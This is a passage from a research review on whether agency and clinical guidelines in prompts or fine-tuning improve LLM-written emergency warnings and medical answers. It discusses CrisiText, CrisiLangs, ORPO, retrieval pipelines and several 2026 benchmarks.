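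The plain and with-guidelines models were each trained and tested with their own kind of prompt, so a difference between them could come from the guidelines in the prompt or from the training. Testing the plain fine-tuned model with FEMA's text, or the other model without it, would have separated the two causes.

### Training against bad warnings

Guidelines can also shape training through examples that break them. *CrisiText* includes 300,000 warnings altered to break guidelines and uses them in odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which trains a model towards good answers and away from bad ones at the same time.

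Ordinary fine-tuning only pulls towards the good answer. For a good warning of *m* tokens, it minimises this loss:

*L*<sub>SFT</sub> = −(1/*m*) Σ log *P*(next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

The loss falls as the model gives each token of the good warning a higher probability, but it includes no direct penalty for bad warnings. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred answers from a set of dialogues, and the probability of the rejected answers rose almost as much as that of the preferred ones. Similarly, a model that learns to write "Move to higher ground" will probably also become more likely to write "Move to lower ground", because the two warnings share most of their words.

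ORPO adds a term that compares the good warning, *y*<sub>w</sub>, with the bad one, *y*<sub>l</sub>:

*L*<sub>ORPO</sub> = *L*<sub>SFT</sub> + λ *L*<sub>OR</sub>

*L*<sub>OR</sub> = −log σ(log *r*), where *r* = odds(*y*<sub>w</sub>) / odds(*y*<sub>l</sub>)

The odds of a warning are *P*/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which keeps long warnings from being at a disadvantage. The function σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The extra loss simplifies to log(1 + 1/*r*), so it shrinks as the good warning's odds rise relative to the other warning's.

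Suppose the good warning has a *P* of 0.5, so its odds are 1. If the bad warning has a *P* of 0.2, its odds are 0.25, *r* is 4 and the extra loss is 0.22. If the bad warning's *P* falls to 0.03, *r* rises to about 32 and the extra loss falls to 0.03.

Gonella and colleagues trained three ORPO models, one for each kind of spoiled warning. The best of them had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.394, against 0.435 for ordinary fine-tuning, and also scored lower on BLEU and BERTScore. In the judge's comparisons with the ordinary model, the ORPO models roughly tied, winning 49% to 51% of the time on tone and 51% to 55% on instructions. ORPO also needed more computing power, so the researchers dropped it.

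The tie may have a mathematical explanation. Hong and colleagues show that the update from the extra term contains the factor 1/(1 + *r*), which is 0.5 when the two warnings are equally likely, 0.2 when *r* is 4 and about 0.03 when *r* is 32. Many of the spoiled warnings, such as the advice to soak up a flood with towels, are easy to tell apart from good ones. If the model quickly learned to give them low probability, ORPO would have turned into ordinary fine-tuning early on. This is an inference, since the researchers don't report the odds during training, and it doesn't explain why the overlap scores were lower instead of equal.

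The lower scores may come from wording that the two warnings share. A warning with spoiled advice still names the right place and describes the right threat, so lowering its probability may also lower the probability of phrases that the good warning needs. Ordinary fine-tuning only trains the model to imitate the reference messages, and ROUGE and BLEU measure similarity to those messages.

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) found a similar tie in a very different task, filling gaps in computer code, where the two methods were level on the main measure. The bad examples in that study were deliberately hard to tell from the good ones. The paper's explanation is that well-chosen good examples already carried most of the information about which answers to prefer. If that also holds for warnings, non-compliant examples would add little to 100,000 compliant ones.

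### Five languages

*CrisiLangs*, released in October 2026, more directly compares prompts with and without guidelines. Gonella and colleagues started with the 1,000 warnings that the experts had reviewed, 500 about natural hazards and 500 about human-caused events. The warnings cover 411 emergencies. One native speaker per language, each from a crisis-management organisation, translated the warnings into Italian, Bulgarian, German and Greek. The researchers used Google Translate for the event descriptions and FEMA's instructions, and changed the emergency number from 911 to 112.

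The researchers set aside 100 events for testing and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the rest in all five languages together, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that included FEMA's instructions. They also tested the model without fine-tuning, using each prompt. Again, the prompts did not include the tone rules.

For the off-the-shelf model, the guidelines raised BLEU only by making the warnings longer. Without the brevity penalty, the average score fell slightly, with large differences between languages. The table gives BLEU without the penalty, at a temperature of 0.2.

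| Language | Off-the-shelf, plain | Off-the-shelf, guidelines | Fine-tuned, plain | Fine-tuned, guidelines | Fine-tuned model the annotator preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.137 | 0.139 | 0.227 | 0.232 | Plain |
| Italian | 0.129 | 0.102 | 0.184 | 0.162 | Plain |
| German | 0.117 | 0.112 | 0.177 | 0.167 | Plain |
| Greek | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.156 | 0.162 | Guidelines |
| Bulgarian | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.138 | 0.128 | Plain |

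Nearly all of the off-the-shelf model's loss comes from Italian and Greek. In English, its wording was about as close to the references with the guidelines as without them. Translation may explain the difference. GPT-4o-mini wrote the English references with the same FEMA text in its prompt, so a model that copies FEMA's phrases will match them fairly often. In Italian and Greek, the model could only copy Google's phrases, while human translators wrote the references. But the small gain in Bulgarian doesn't fit this explanation.

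After fine-tuning, scores were almost the same with and without guidelines in the prompt. Across all languages, ROUGE-L was 0.331 without guidelines and 0.330 with them, BLEU was 0.177 and 0.171, and BERTScore was 0.916 and 0.914. The average lengths were 295 and 299 characters, close to the references' 304.

Temperature mattered far more. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 raised the plain fine-tuned model's ROUGE-L from 0.259 to 0.331. Low temperatures favour predictable wording, which overlap metrics reward almost automatically, but all five annotators also chose 0.2 most often in both conditions when they compared warnings written at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. *CrisiText* ran all its Llama comparisons at a temperature of 1, which these annotators would probably have liked less.

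### What the annotators preferred

Five native speakers, one per language, each with professional experience in crisis management, read the fine-tuned models' warnings for 50 test events. For each event and condition, they chose among the warnings generated at the three temperatures. At the end, each said which of the two models was better overall, and four chose the plain model.

This is weak evidence against guidelines. Nobody recorded which warning was better for each event, the one written with guidelines or the one without, so the comparison rests on five overall verdicts. If all five annotators had chosen at random, a split of at least four to one in either direction would have happened three times in eight. Each annotator also judged a different language, so there is only one verdict per language.

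The Italian, German and English annotators preferred the plain model. The Italian annotator thought it used better terminology and gave more specific warnings about the event. The German annotator found its language better and its warnings slightly more accurate. The English annotator also cited accuracy, but saw only a narrow difference. The Greek annotator preferred the model with guidelines because its warnings were clearer, better structured and more effective at conveying urgency.

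The tone rules behind the training examples tried to limit urgency, but people disagree about whether emergency messages should sound urgent. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* reports that the University of Texas at Austin ran preparedness advertisements on Facebook in February 2025. The AI-written advertisements caused more concern, while the human-written ones made viewers feel safer. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, pointed out that people who feel safe may not bother to prepare. Although these were advertisements rather than warnings, the result is a reason not to treat calm wording as an improvement in itself.

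The Bulgarian result is much less likely to be due to chance than the overall verdicts. Because of errors in the text, the annotator rejected all three candidates for 13 of the 50 events in the with-guidelines condition and for none in the plain condition. If a rejection were equally likely in either condition, all 13 would be in the same condition only about once in 4,000 tries. So the model given guidelines wrote worse Bulgarian than the plain model, at least by this annotator's standards. But the researchers trained each model only once, and a second training run might not give the same result.

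The comments on the Bulgarian and German output mention grammatical errors and unfinished text, mostly from the model with guidelines. These language problems don't show whether the guidelines improved the advice, but an unfinished warning is unfit to send even if its advice is good.

### Why the guidelines didn't help after fine-tuning

Gonella and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had made the guidelines redundant, because Llama had already learned from thousands of warnings that apply them. This fits the near-ties in both projects. If they are right, guidelines should also matter more for hazards missing from the training data, and *CrisiText* found some support for that. But redundant text should be harmless, so redundancy can't explain the Bulgarian failures or the annotators' complaints about accuracy.

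They also suggest that a long block of instructions dilutes the model's attention to the event. The Italian annotator's comment about less specific warnings supports this, and so do the off-the-shelf warnings in *CrisiText* that missed the current event. But the Greek annotator praised the specific information in the warnings written with guidelines, which is evidence against it.

*CrisiText* offers a better test of whether a prompt's length alone lowers scores, and its results mostly suggest that it doesn't. Adding earlier warnings also made the prompt longer, but it improved every automatic score, and the longest prompts, which combined FEMA's instructions with earlier warnings, scored highest. However, the *CrisiText* models had around 80,000 training examples, while *CrisiLangs* had 4,000 across five languages, so a model may need a lot of training before it can find the event in a long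 prompt. Neither project tried padding a prompt to the same length with irrelevant text, which would show whether the length or the content lowers the scores.

*CrisiText* gives a different explanation, which is that the repeated FEMA text may distort training. This is possible only if the model is also trained to predict the prompt, as the explanation implies. Suppose a prompt has 600 tokens of FEMA text and 100 tokens of events, followed by a 70-token warning. The warning is then only 9% of the text the model learns to predict. The FEMA text is the same for every flood, so the model soon predicts it almost perfectly, and the loss is low even if the warnings still need improvement. The researchers kept the version with the lowest loss on held-back data, so they could have stopped training too early.

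The same mechanism could explain some of the bad Bulgarian. A model trained on its prompt would have practised writing long passages of machine-translated Bulgarian, including any errors Google Translate made. The plain model would have practised on much less machine-translated text, since only its event descriptions came from Google. This is speculation, and it does not explain the Greek result.

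Truncation is another possible cause, though this too is an inference. Gonella and colleagues capped training texts at 1,024 tokens. In *CrisiText*, they had used that cap for English prompts with a single set of FEMA instructions, and about 2,000 tokens for longer prompts. *CrisiLangs* prompts needed more room because an event can have several hazard labels, each with its own instructions, and Llama typically splits Greek and Bulgarian into more tokens than English. Some training examples with guidelines probably exceeded the cap, while those without them would rarely have come near it.

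The effect would depend on which end of the text was cut. *CrisiText* cut texts from the beginning. If *CrisiLangs* did the same, the model would have been trained on prompts that started partway through the instructions, then tested on complete ones. If it cut the end instead, the model would have been trained on warnings with their endings missing, which would fit the complaints about unfinished text fairly well.

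Greek again doesn't fit the truncation explanation. Its prompts should have been among the longest, yet the Greek annotator preferred the model with guidelines. The limit of 128 tokens on the model's output could also have cut warnings short, but it applied equally in both conditions. It would be easy to check for truncation by counting the tokens in the 4,000 training examples. If any were truncated, retraining with a higher cap on their length would fix it.

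### A newer and stronger model

These results don't show how guidelines affect a current model's warnings. A model that follows instructions better would probably stay within 300 characters with or without FEMA's text. It would also already have more information about floods, so the guidelines might add less.

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, November 2026), a pilot study, comes closest to testing whether guidelines in the prompt improve emergency warnings, although its rules came from a developer rather than an agency. It tested a weather-preparedness assistant that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by replaying 117 cases, most built from real US weather alerts, and varying the instructions and data the model received. It measured whether the model noticed a threat, not the quality of its advice.

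One instruction was to say so briefly if no alerts were active and "not invent urgency". In a sparse prompt without this instruction, the model reported some level of threat on 28 of 32 quiet days. Adding it cut this to 10. With the assistant's full prompt, the model raised no false alarms, and removing the instruction produced only one, because other instructions in the prompt already had much the same effect. The instruction could be redundant in a similar way after fine-tuning, if the training examples had already taught the model not to invent urgency.

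Most of the false alarms were mild. With the sparse prompt, the model rated 27 of the quiet days "minor" and one "moderate", so the rule mainly changed "minor" ratings to "none". How much of an improvement this is depends on how much harm a needless minor warning does.

Another of Fadurudeen's instructions told the model to admit that it couldn't see live alerts and to point people to official sources. This didn't reduce false reassurance. When the model couldn't see the official alerts, it described conditions as calm or free of immediate threat in 26 of 69 cases where an alert was in force, and in 31 of 69 with the instruction, a difference well within chance. Even with the instruction, it admitted that it couldn't see live alerts in only 12 cases. Giving it the alerts brought the number of false reassurances to zero, even with the sparse prompt. Fadurudeen built the assistant and labelled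 every answer alone, so a second rater is needed to confirm the exact counts, but is unlikely to eliminate the gap between 31 and zero. For the county's emergency office, adding a current report on the Alder River to the prompt may help more than adding another rule about how to describe the river.

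## Do guidelines help more with hazards the model was not trained on?

*CrisiText* suggests that they do. FEMA's instructions made little difference to models fine-tuned on every hazard, but they clearly improved the advice when the hazard was missing from the fine-tuning examples. This fits the idea that fine-tuning on a hazard makes its guidelines redundant. However, the experiment covers only three hazards and doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of training.

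### Leaving one hazard out

Gonella and colleagues chose three hazards with distinct FEMA instructions: violent attacks, tornadoes and winter weather. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two of them and tested it on the third, repeating this so that each hazard was held out once. Each time, they trained one model with plain prompts and another with FEMA's instructions in the prompt. They used only emergencies with a single hazard label, and cut each hazard to 1,500 examples so that differences in the amount of data wouldn't affect the results.

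In the test, the with-guidelines model received FEMA's text for the held-out hazard, which it hadn't seen during fine-tuning. The plain model received only the chain of events. Suppose the plain model had trained on attacks and tornadoes and then had to warn Millbrook about a flood. It would have learned what a warning looks like, but much of the advice in its training data would be about escaping an attacker or sheltering from the wind, so it could easily make the mistake of sending Eastside residents to the basement.

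For hazards left out of training, the automatic judge preferred warnings from the model with FEMA's guidelines in 74% of comparisons for attacks, 63% for tornadoes and 71% for winter weather. When both models had been trained on all the hazards, the one with the guidelines won only about 53% of the choices that went to either model.

The tornado percentage could be based on as few as 78 comparisons. If so, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 73%. That whole range still favours the guidelines, but the gap between tornadoes and the other two hazards could be due to chance.

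### Why only the advice should change

Most *CrisiText* warnings have two sentences: an alert that describes the threat, and advice that tells people which protective action to take. In Millbrook, the alert might be "The Alder River is overflowing onto River Street". Both prompts contain that fact, so a model can write the alert without guidelines. The advice, "Move to higher ground", isn't in the description of the event, so the model has to get it from the guidelines, from similar warnings in its fine-tuning data, or from its original training.

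Gonella and colleagues scored the alert and the advice separately. Averaged over the three hazards, ROUGE-1 for the alert was 0.510 without the instructions and 0.508 with them, while ROUGE-1 for the advice rose from 0.249 to 0.269. The score for the whole message rose less, from 0.379 to 0.390, because it includes the alert, which barely changed.

The gain in advice is small in absolute terms, less than half an extra matching word in a 20-word sentence. The judge's preferences suggest a more noticeable improvement, which is possible because correcting one wrong action may change only a word or two.

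Both measures favour FEMA's advice because the reference messages and the judge's prompt draw on FEMA's text. The measures can assess compliance with FEMA's instructions, but not whether the advice would keep more people safe.

### Perplexity and the tornado result

Gonella and colleagues suggest that tornado advice gained least because Llama already knew it. To check, they measured the model's perplexity on FEMA's instructions for each hazard. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

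PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(token | earlier tokens))

If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model, perhaps because it was trained on that text or similar ones.

| Held-out hazard | Perplexity of FEMA's text | Advice ROUGE-1, plain | Advice ROUGE-1, with guidelines | Gain in advice BERTScore | Judge prefers with-guidelines |
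|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 6.7 | 0.271 | 0.272 | 0.011 | 63% |
| Attack | 8.3 | 0.261 | 0.296 | 0.010 | 74% |
| Winter weather | 9.1 | 0.215 | 0.238 | 0.026 | 71% |

Three hazards are too few to establish that guidelines help more when a hazard's text has higher perplexity. The tornado text has the lowest perplexity, and tornado advice gained least on ROUGE-1 and in the judge's comparisons. But even if perplexity had nothing to do with the gains, the hazard with the lowest perplexity would have the smallest gain one time in three. The other two hazards don't follow the pattern on these measures, since winter weather has the highest perplexity but attacks gained more. On BERTScore, winter weather gained most, but tornadoes gained slightly more than attacks.

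Perplexity is also an indirect measure of what a model has learned about a hazard. Short, plain sentences are easy to predict even for a model that has learned little about tornadoes. And a model that predicts FEMA's sentences well might not produce the same advice when asked for a warning. The plain models' scores are more direct evidence. Their advice was closest to the references for tornadoes and furthest from them for winter weather, which supports the idea that the model needed less help with tornadoes. But some of that could be transfer from the other hazards, since a model trained on winter storms has learned to tell people to stay indoors, which is also useful advice in a tornado.

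Fine-tuning made all three FEMA texts harder for the model to predict. Perplexity rose to 8.2 for tornadoes, 9.7 for attacks and 11.1 for winter weather. Training on a narrow set of warnings may therefore have made the model worse at recalling advice on other hazards. If so, the guidelines were partly making up for a loss caused by fine-tuning. Testing the off-the-shelf model's advice on the same events would help show whether that happened.

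Llama's training data probably included text about blizzards before fine-tuning, so the model may already know about a hazard that was held out. Tests that use guidelines newer than the model have the same problem. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that GPT-4o sometimes followed medical recommendations published after its release. An inspection of 20 such cases found several reasons: some new guidelines repeated old advice, some recommendations needed no new knowledge, and the automatic judge sometimes accepted a loose match.

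### The prompt or the training?

As in the main *CrisiText* comparison, each model was tested with the same kind of prompt it was trained with. The better advice could therefore come from FEMA's text for the held-out hazard in the test prompt, or from training with FEMA's text for the other two hazards.

Gonella and colleagues conclude that including guidelines in training helps a model adapt to new protocols later. This is plausible, because repeated training on good advice drawn from guidelines in the prompt can teach a model to use the guidelines it is given. But the off-the-shelf Llama, which had no such training, also gave fuller recommendations when it had guidelines, so some of the benefit may not require it.

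The researchers didn't test guidelines in fine-tuning separately from guidelines in the prompt, so the experiment supports using them in both. An emergency office that has fine-tuned a model on prompts without guidelines can't assume that adding instructions for a new hazard will work as well.

### Rules that differ by place

Hazards the model was trained on can also come with unfamiliar rules. A European warning should give the emergency number as 112, but 911 is far more common in training text that is mostly American. For *CrisiLangs*, Gonella and colleagues changed 911 to 112 in both the guidelines and the messages, so the training examples always agreed with the guidelines. They could have tested a conflict by leaving 911 in the training messages, putting 112 only in the guidelines, and counting how often the model used each number.

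Without local rules, models tend to fall back on American information. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which evaluated chatbots' responses to mental health crises, found that the chatbots commonly gave US-centric contact details even though the researchers ran the tests outside the United States. Someone in crisis who calls one of those numbers from another country may not reach anyone.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, in medicine, of supplying the right local rules. It used *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference work with US and International editions. A Gemini model found places where the editions gave different advice and wrote patient cases in which the right management depended on the difference. There were 731 pairs of cases, each pair made up of a US version and an International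 version. Seven Gemini models then proposed how to manage each patient, and an automatic judge decided whether each plan followed the edition for that region.

With no guideline text, the models followed the US edition 11.1 percentage points more often than the International one, even though the prompt named the region. Adding the matching edition raised compliance on the International cases by 18.9 points, to 77.0%. Compliance on the US cases reached 82.4%, which implies a gain of about 13 points. So the guidelines helped more, in percentage points, where the models had been weaker.

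The difference mostly disappears when measured as the share of failures that the guidelines removed, which was about 45% on International cases and 43% on US cases. Models that start lower have more room to improve, so a larger gain doesn't necessarily mean that they use the text better.

Bergamaschi and colleagues also noticed that models' answers to British cases could mention the emergency number 999 or an NHS service but use thresholds for diagnosis or treatment more typical of the US. A warning could have the same problem. A checklist that covers only the emergency number would pass a message that correctly gives 112 but includes advice meant for another country.

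### Rules that change

Updating a rule creates a similar problem, because a model's training data may contain many copies of the old version. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 630 more cases based on recent changes to the US edition. The models followed the new advice 70.9% of the time without help. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the revised edition added 15.0. When the researchers supplied the old edition instead, every model did worse than with no guideline. Supplying the wrong regional edition also sharply reduced compliance on both US and International cases.

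A model given the right version of a guideline may not apply all of it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 real revisions to clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models each old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline and asked them to update it. An automatic judge checked whether each answer recognised the change and whether it included every part of it.

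The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully applied only 77.9%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, recognised 90.8% and fully applied 58.5%. It had the most trouble applying new rules that replaced old ones outright, recognising 94.5% of them but fully applying only 41.1%. However, there were only 73 of these replacements, and the variation between types of revision could be chance.

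Qwen3-4B failed to apply the revision fully in 41.5% of its answers but kept outdated content in only 5.9%. More often, it left something out, such as a condition on who should receive the treatment, or got the strength of the recommendation wrong. These errors suggest that the model's old knowledge was not the main problem. Even the outdated content may not have come from memory, because the old rule was also in the prompt.

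Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over the old recommendation. The share of answers with outdated content fell to 4.3%, and the share that were clinically correct rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully applied the updated evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. Telling a model to prefer the new rule can help it choose between versions, but it doesn't make the model include every detail.

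Some of these omissions are harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, a sample weighted toward certain types of case, and judged 144 incomplete, including 61 that were clinically wrong. The equivalent in a flood warning might be "Evacuate" when the revised rule says to evacuate only from ground floors. The warning would reflect the new advice but omit its limit, sending people on upper floors out into the water.

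### Supplied text against memory

Experiments with simple facts isolate the conflict better, because researchers can first record a model's answer and then contradict it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 facts, many of them about films and books. Each question followed a false statement, such as one naming the wrong director.

Current models nearly always accepted the false statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer before the false statement appeared, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Better-known facts were harder to override in this second set-up. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false statement for 84.6% of the most obscure third of the facts, but for only 53.8% of the best-known third.

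The wording of the request also mattered. All five models followed the document almost every time when told to answer only from it, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. If these results carry over to warnings, the county should put its flood rules in the first request and say that they take precedence. However, writing a warning is harder than naming a film director, and a model could accept a rule when asked about it but still fail to follow it when writing.

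Models can also apply rules that reverse familiar ones, at least when the task is simple. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) described penalty shootouts with altered rules, such as awarding a point for missing the net, and asked models who had won. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were always right. Other models were right about 90% of the time, and made more mistakes when the rules were altered. Several of the non-reasoning models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

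This tendency to follow the prompt is useful only if the prompt is right. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed models pseudoscientific rules with worked examples, then asked them questions about the real world. The wording hinted, for instance, that the rules were somebody's personal theory, but didn't say they were false. Of the answers that matched either the truth or the false rule, 55.08% were true for GPT-5.6 Sol and only 13.56% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

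The worked examples caused many of the false answers. In a separate test on base versions of Qwen3, removing the examples raised the share of true answers by about 30 points, while removing only the statement of the rule raised it by 7.5. An office that updates its written instructions but leaves old sample warnings in the prompt could still get the old advice. For Harlow County, replacing 911 with 112 in the rules would help little if two sample messages below them still gave 911 as the number to call.

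## Do clinical guidelines in the prompt improve medical answers?

Clinical guidelines in the prompt usually improve medical answers, and the improvement is clearer than in emergency warnings. In most of the studies below, models answered medical questions more accurately when they had the relevant guideline text, and in the most careful study they also made up far less. One likely reason is that a doctor's question can depend on details a model is less likely to remember, such as a dose, an age limit or the official strength of a recommendation, whereas Llama probably already knew that people should keep out of flood water. Most of these tests mainly score whether an answer's content agrees with the guideline and do little to assess its form.

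### Retrieving a cancer guideline

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions about Germany's guideline on mouth cancer, with and without passages from the guideline. The guideline is 156 pages long and comes from 24 medical societies and other organisations. Twenty-two questions asked for facts, 17 asked about the grade of a recommendation or the evidence behind it, and 11 asked for a clinical decision or described a patient.

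The researchers used retrieval, which worked in five steps:

1. Software extracted the text and cut it into chunks of about 400 tokens. Neighbouring chunks overlapped by 64 tokens, so a sentence at a boundary was less likely to lose its context.
2. Two searches ranked the chunks for each question. One compared embeddings, so it could match "removing lymph nodes from the neck" to a passage on "neck dissection". The other, a long-established method called BM25, looked for shared words and gave rare ones more weight, which helps with drug names.
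3. A formula merged the two rankings.
4. Another model read the question alongside each of the top 20 chunks and scored how relevant the chunk was. This is slower than comparing embeddings, so it is practical only for a shortlist.
5. The five best chunks, about 2,000 tokens in all, went into the prompt.

The formula in the third step is called reciprocal-rank fusion:

score = 1/(60 + rank in the first search) + 1/(60 + rank in the second search)

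The formula favours chunks that both searches find. A chunk that both searches rank 20th scores 0.025, while a chunk that one search ranks first and the other misses scores 0.016.

The five chunks included the right part of the guideline about 92% of the time. The models then answered at a temperature of 0.2, with the same general instructions in both conditions.

Experts could nearly always tell which answers had used the guideline, so the researchers gave the experts' ratings less weight than those of an automatic judge, Claude Sonnet 5. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer taken from the guideline and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. It also flagged hallucinations, meaning made-up details or claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge.

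| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with guidelines | Gain (95% interval) | Answers with hallucinations | Gain on 25 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% | 1.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% | 1.24 |
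| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% | 0.64 |
| All five | – | – | 0.64 (0.47 to 0.80) | 42% → 4% | 1.11 |

On the original 50 questions, the gains were large for the three weaker models and not statistically significant for the two stronger ones. The experts' ratings rose by 0.61 on average, almost the same as the judge's.

Hallucinations fell sharply in every model. GPT-5 hallucinated in 14 of its 50 answers without the guideline, but in only two of those written with it. Its accuracy score barely reflects this because a 4 on the scale means "mostly correct with minor errors", so an answer with one invented detail can still score well. A doctor might act on that detail, so the drop in hallucinations may matter more than a third of a point in accuracy.

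The 42% hallucination rate without the guideline may overstate how often these models hallucinate in ordinary use. The prompt asked for recommendation grades "where possible", which could have encouraged a model without the guideline to guess them. If the prompt hadn't asked for grades, the models might have hallucinated less without the guideline, and adding it might have lowered the rate by less.

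The guideline also made answers shorter, from an average of 484 words to 264. Judges' common preference for long answers can't explain the result, since the answer with guidelines was longer in only 4% of pairs. When Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length, the average gain in accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The adjusted figure is probably too low, because retrieval caused the change in length. A model that has the relevant passage doesn't need to cover every possibility, so it makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

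The 25 new questions came from the same guideline, and two surgeons checked them against the source. The average gain rose to 1.11 points, and hallucinations fell from 32% to 1%. GPT-5's gain of 0.64 was now significant, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.07. A 20-question pilot on another German guideline, about a jaw disease caused by certain drugs, gave a similar average gain of 1.07.

Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that a model unsurprisingly does better on questions about a guideline when given it. The experiment is useful because it holds each model fixed and measures the size of that improvement. It doesn't test whether doctors make better decisions with these answers, and both guidelines come from the same specialty.

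### Beating experts who had no guidelines

*Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency* (Széll, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a second comparison, with a weaker design, and covers anaesthesia for bone and joint surgery. Three experienced anaesthetists and three OpenAI models answered 34 questions. Two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, answered both with and without guideline excerpts. GPT-5.2 also served as an automatic judge, comparing each model's answer with each expert's.

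GPT-4o won 79.4% of its comparisons without guidelines and 91.2% with them. GPT-5.2 went from 95.1% to 97.1%. Each percentage is based on 102 comparisons, so GPT-4o gained 12 wins and GPT-5.2 gained two. GPT-4o's gain varied by opponent, with seven more wins against one expert and only one more against another. The researchers call the improvement significant but report no statistical test of the change in win rate.

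These numbers don't show that the models are better anaesthetists than the experts. The models were given the same guidelines that the judge checked answers against, while the experts had none. Answers were also limited to two or three sentences, which the researchers think may have put the experts at a disadvantage. Giving the judge the guidelines is a reasonable way to measure compliance with them, but a fair comparison would have let the experts read them too.

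A more direct test would have compared GPT-4o's answers given with guidelines in the prompt to its answers given without them. Comparing both with experts is less sensitive, because an answer that already beats the expert without guidelines can't score any higher, however much the guidelines improve it. The excerpts were also limited in scope, since only 22 questions matched a published guideline. Seven matched a review article, and five had no matching guideline.

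The paper's title also claims that guidelines make answers more consistent, but the paper's results don't support this. The researchers had each model answer every question three times, and the judge scored each pair of answers 2 for consistent, 1 for partly consistent and 0 for inconsistent. With guidelines, GPT-5.2's share of fully consistent pairs rose from 66.7% to 80.4%, but its average score rose by only 0.108 (95% interval −0.059 to 0.275), so the true effect could be zero. GPT-4o's average score fell by 0.039, which could also be due to chance.

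### When retrieval finds the wrong passage

In an earlier German study, *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025), human experts rated the answers GPT-4o-mini gave to 85 questions, with and without guidelines on stroke and on narrowed arteries in the neck. The model answered 17 questions correctly (20.0%) without the guidelines and 49 (57.6%) with them. Wrong answers fell from 28 to 13, and the experts rated the rest inaccurate rather than wrong.

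Three other models, all with retrieval, answered correctly between 56.6% and 70.6% of the time. The study didn't test them without retrieval, so their results can't show how much the guidelines helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but the differences among the four models with retrieval were small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the remaining errors came from the search. The four models gave 50 wrong answers between them, and one of the researchers traced 40 of these to missing or unsuitable passages. Some passages confused surgery on the neck artery with inserting a stent, and the text extraction software had made some tables unreadable. The model misread suitable passages or invented something beyond them in only eight cases.

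Vach and colleagues had searched by meaning alone, so they then tested other methods, including BM25, which matches words. BM25 found the right chunk among its top five results for 82.0% of test questions, compared with 74.7% for their original method, but the difference wasn't significant. The test may also have favoured BM25, because a language model wrote each question from the chunk the search had to find and probably reused some of its words.

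Neither keyword search nor search by meaning is always better, which is a good reason to merge them, as Vollmer and colleagues did. In a larger study of Brazilian guidelines, *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) tested both with the same 14-billion-parameter model. The model judged 90.0% of true-or-false statements correctly with BM25, a keyword search, and 87.9% with a search by meaning. On open questions, it scored only 58.2% with BM25 and 86.7% with the search by meaning. The false statements in the first test often changed a dose or an interval, and matching words is a good way to find the sentence that gives the correct one.

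### Supplying the guideline as a decision tree

With retrieval, the model still has to work out how a rule applies to the patient. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support*, Oniani, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried giving models more structure, using US guidelines on treating COVID-19 outside hospital. They invented 39 patients to cover every path through the guideline and compared a plain prompt with three ways of supplying the rules. In one, software followed a decision tree and asked the model a single question at each branch. The other two put the whole guideline in the prompt, one as if-then instructions and the other as computer code.

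| Model | Plain | Decision tree | If-then instructions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA-13b | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

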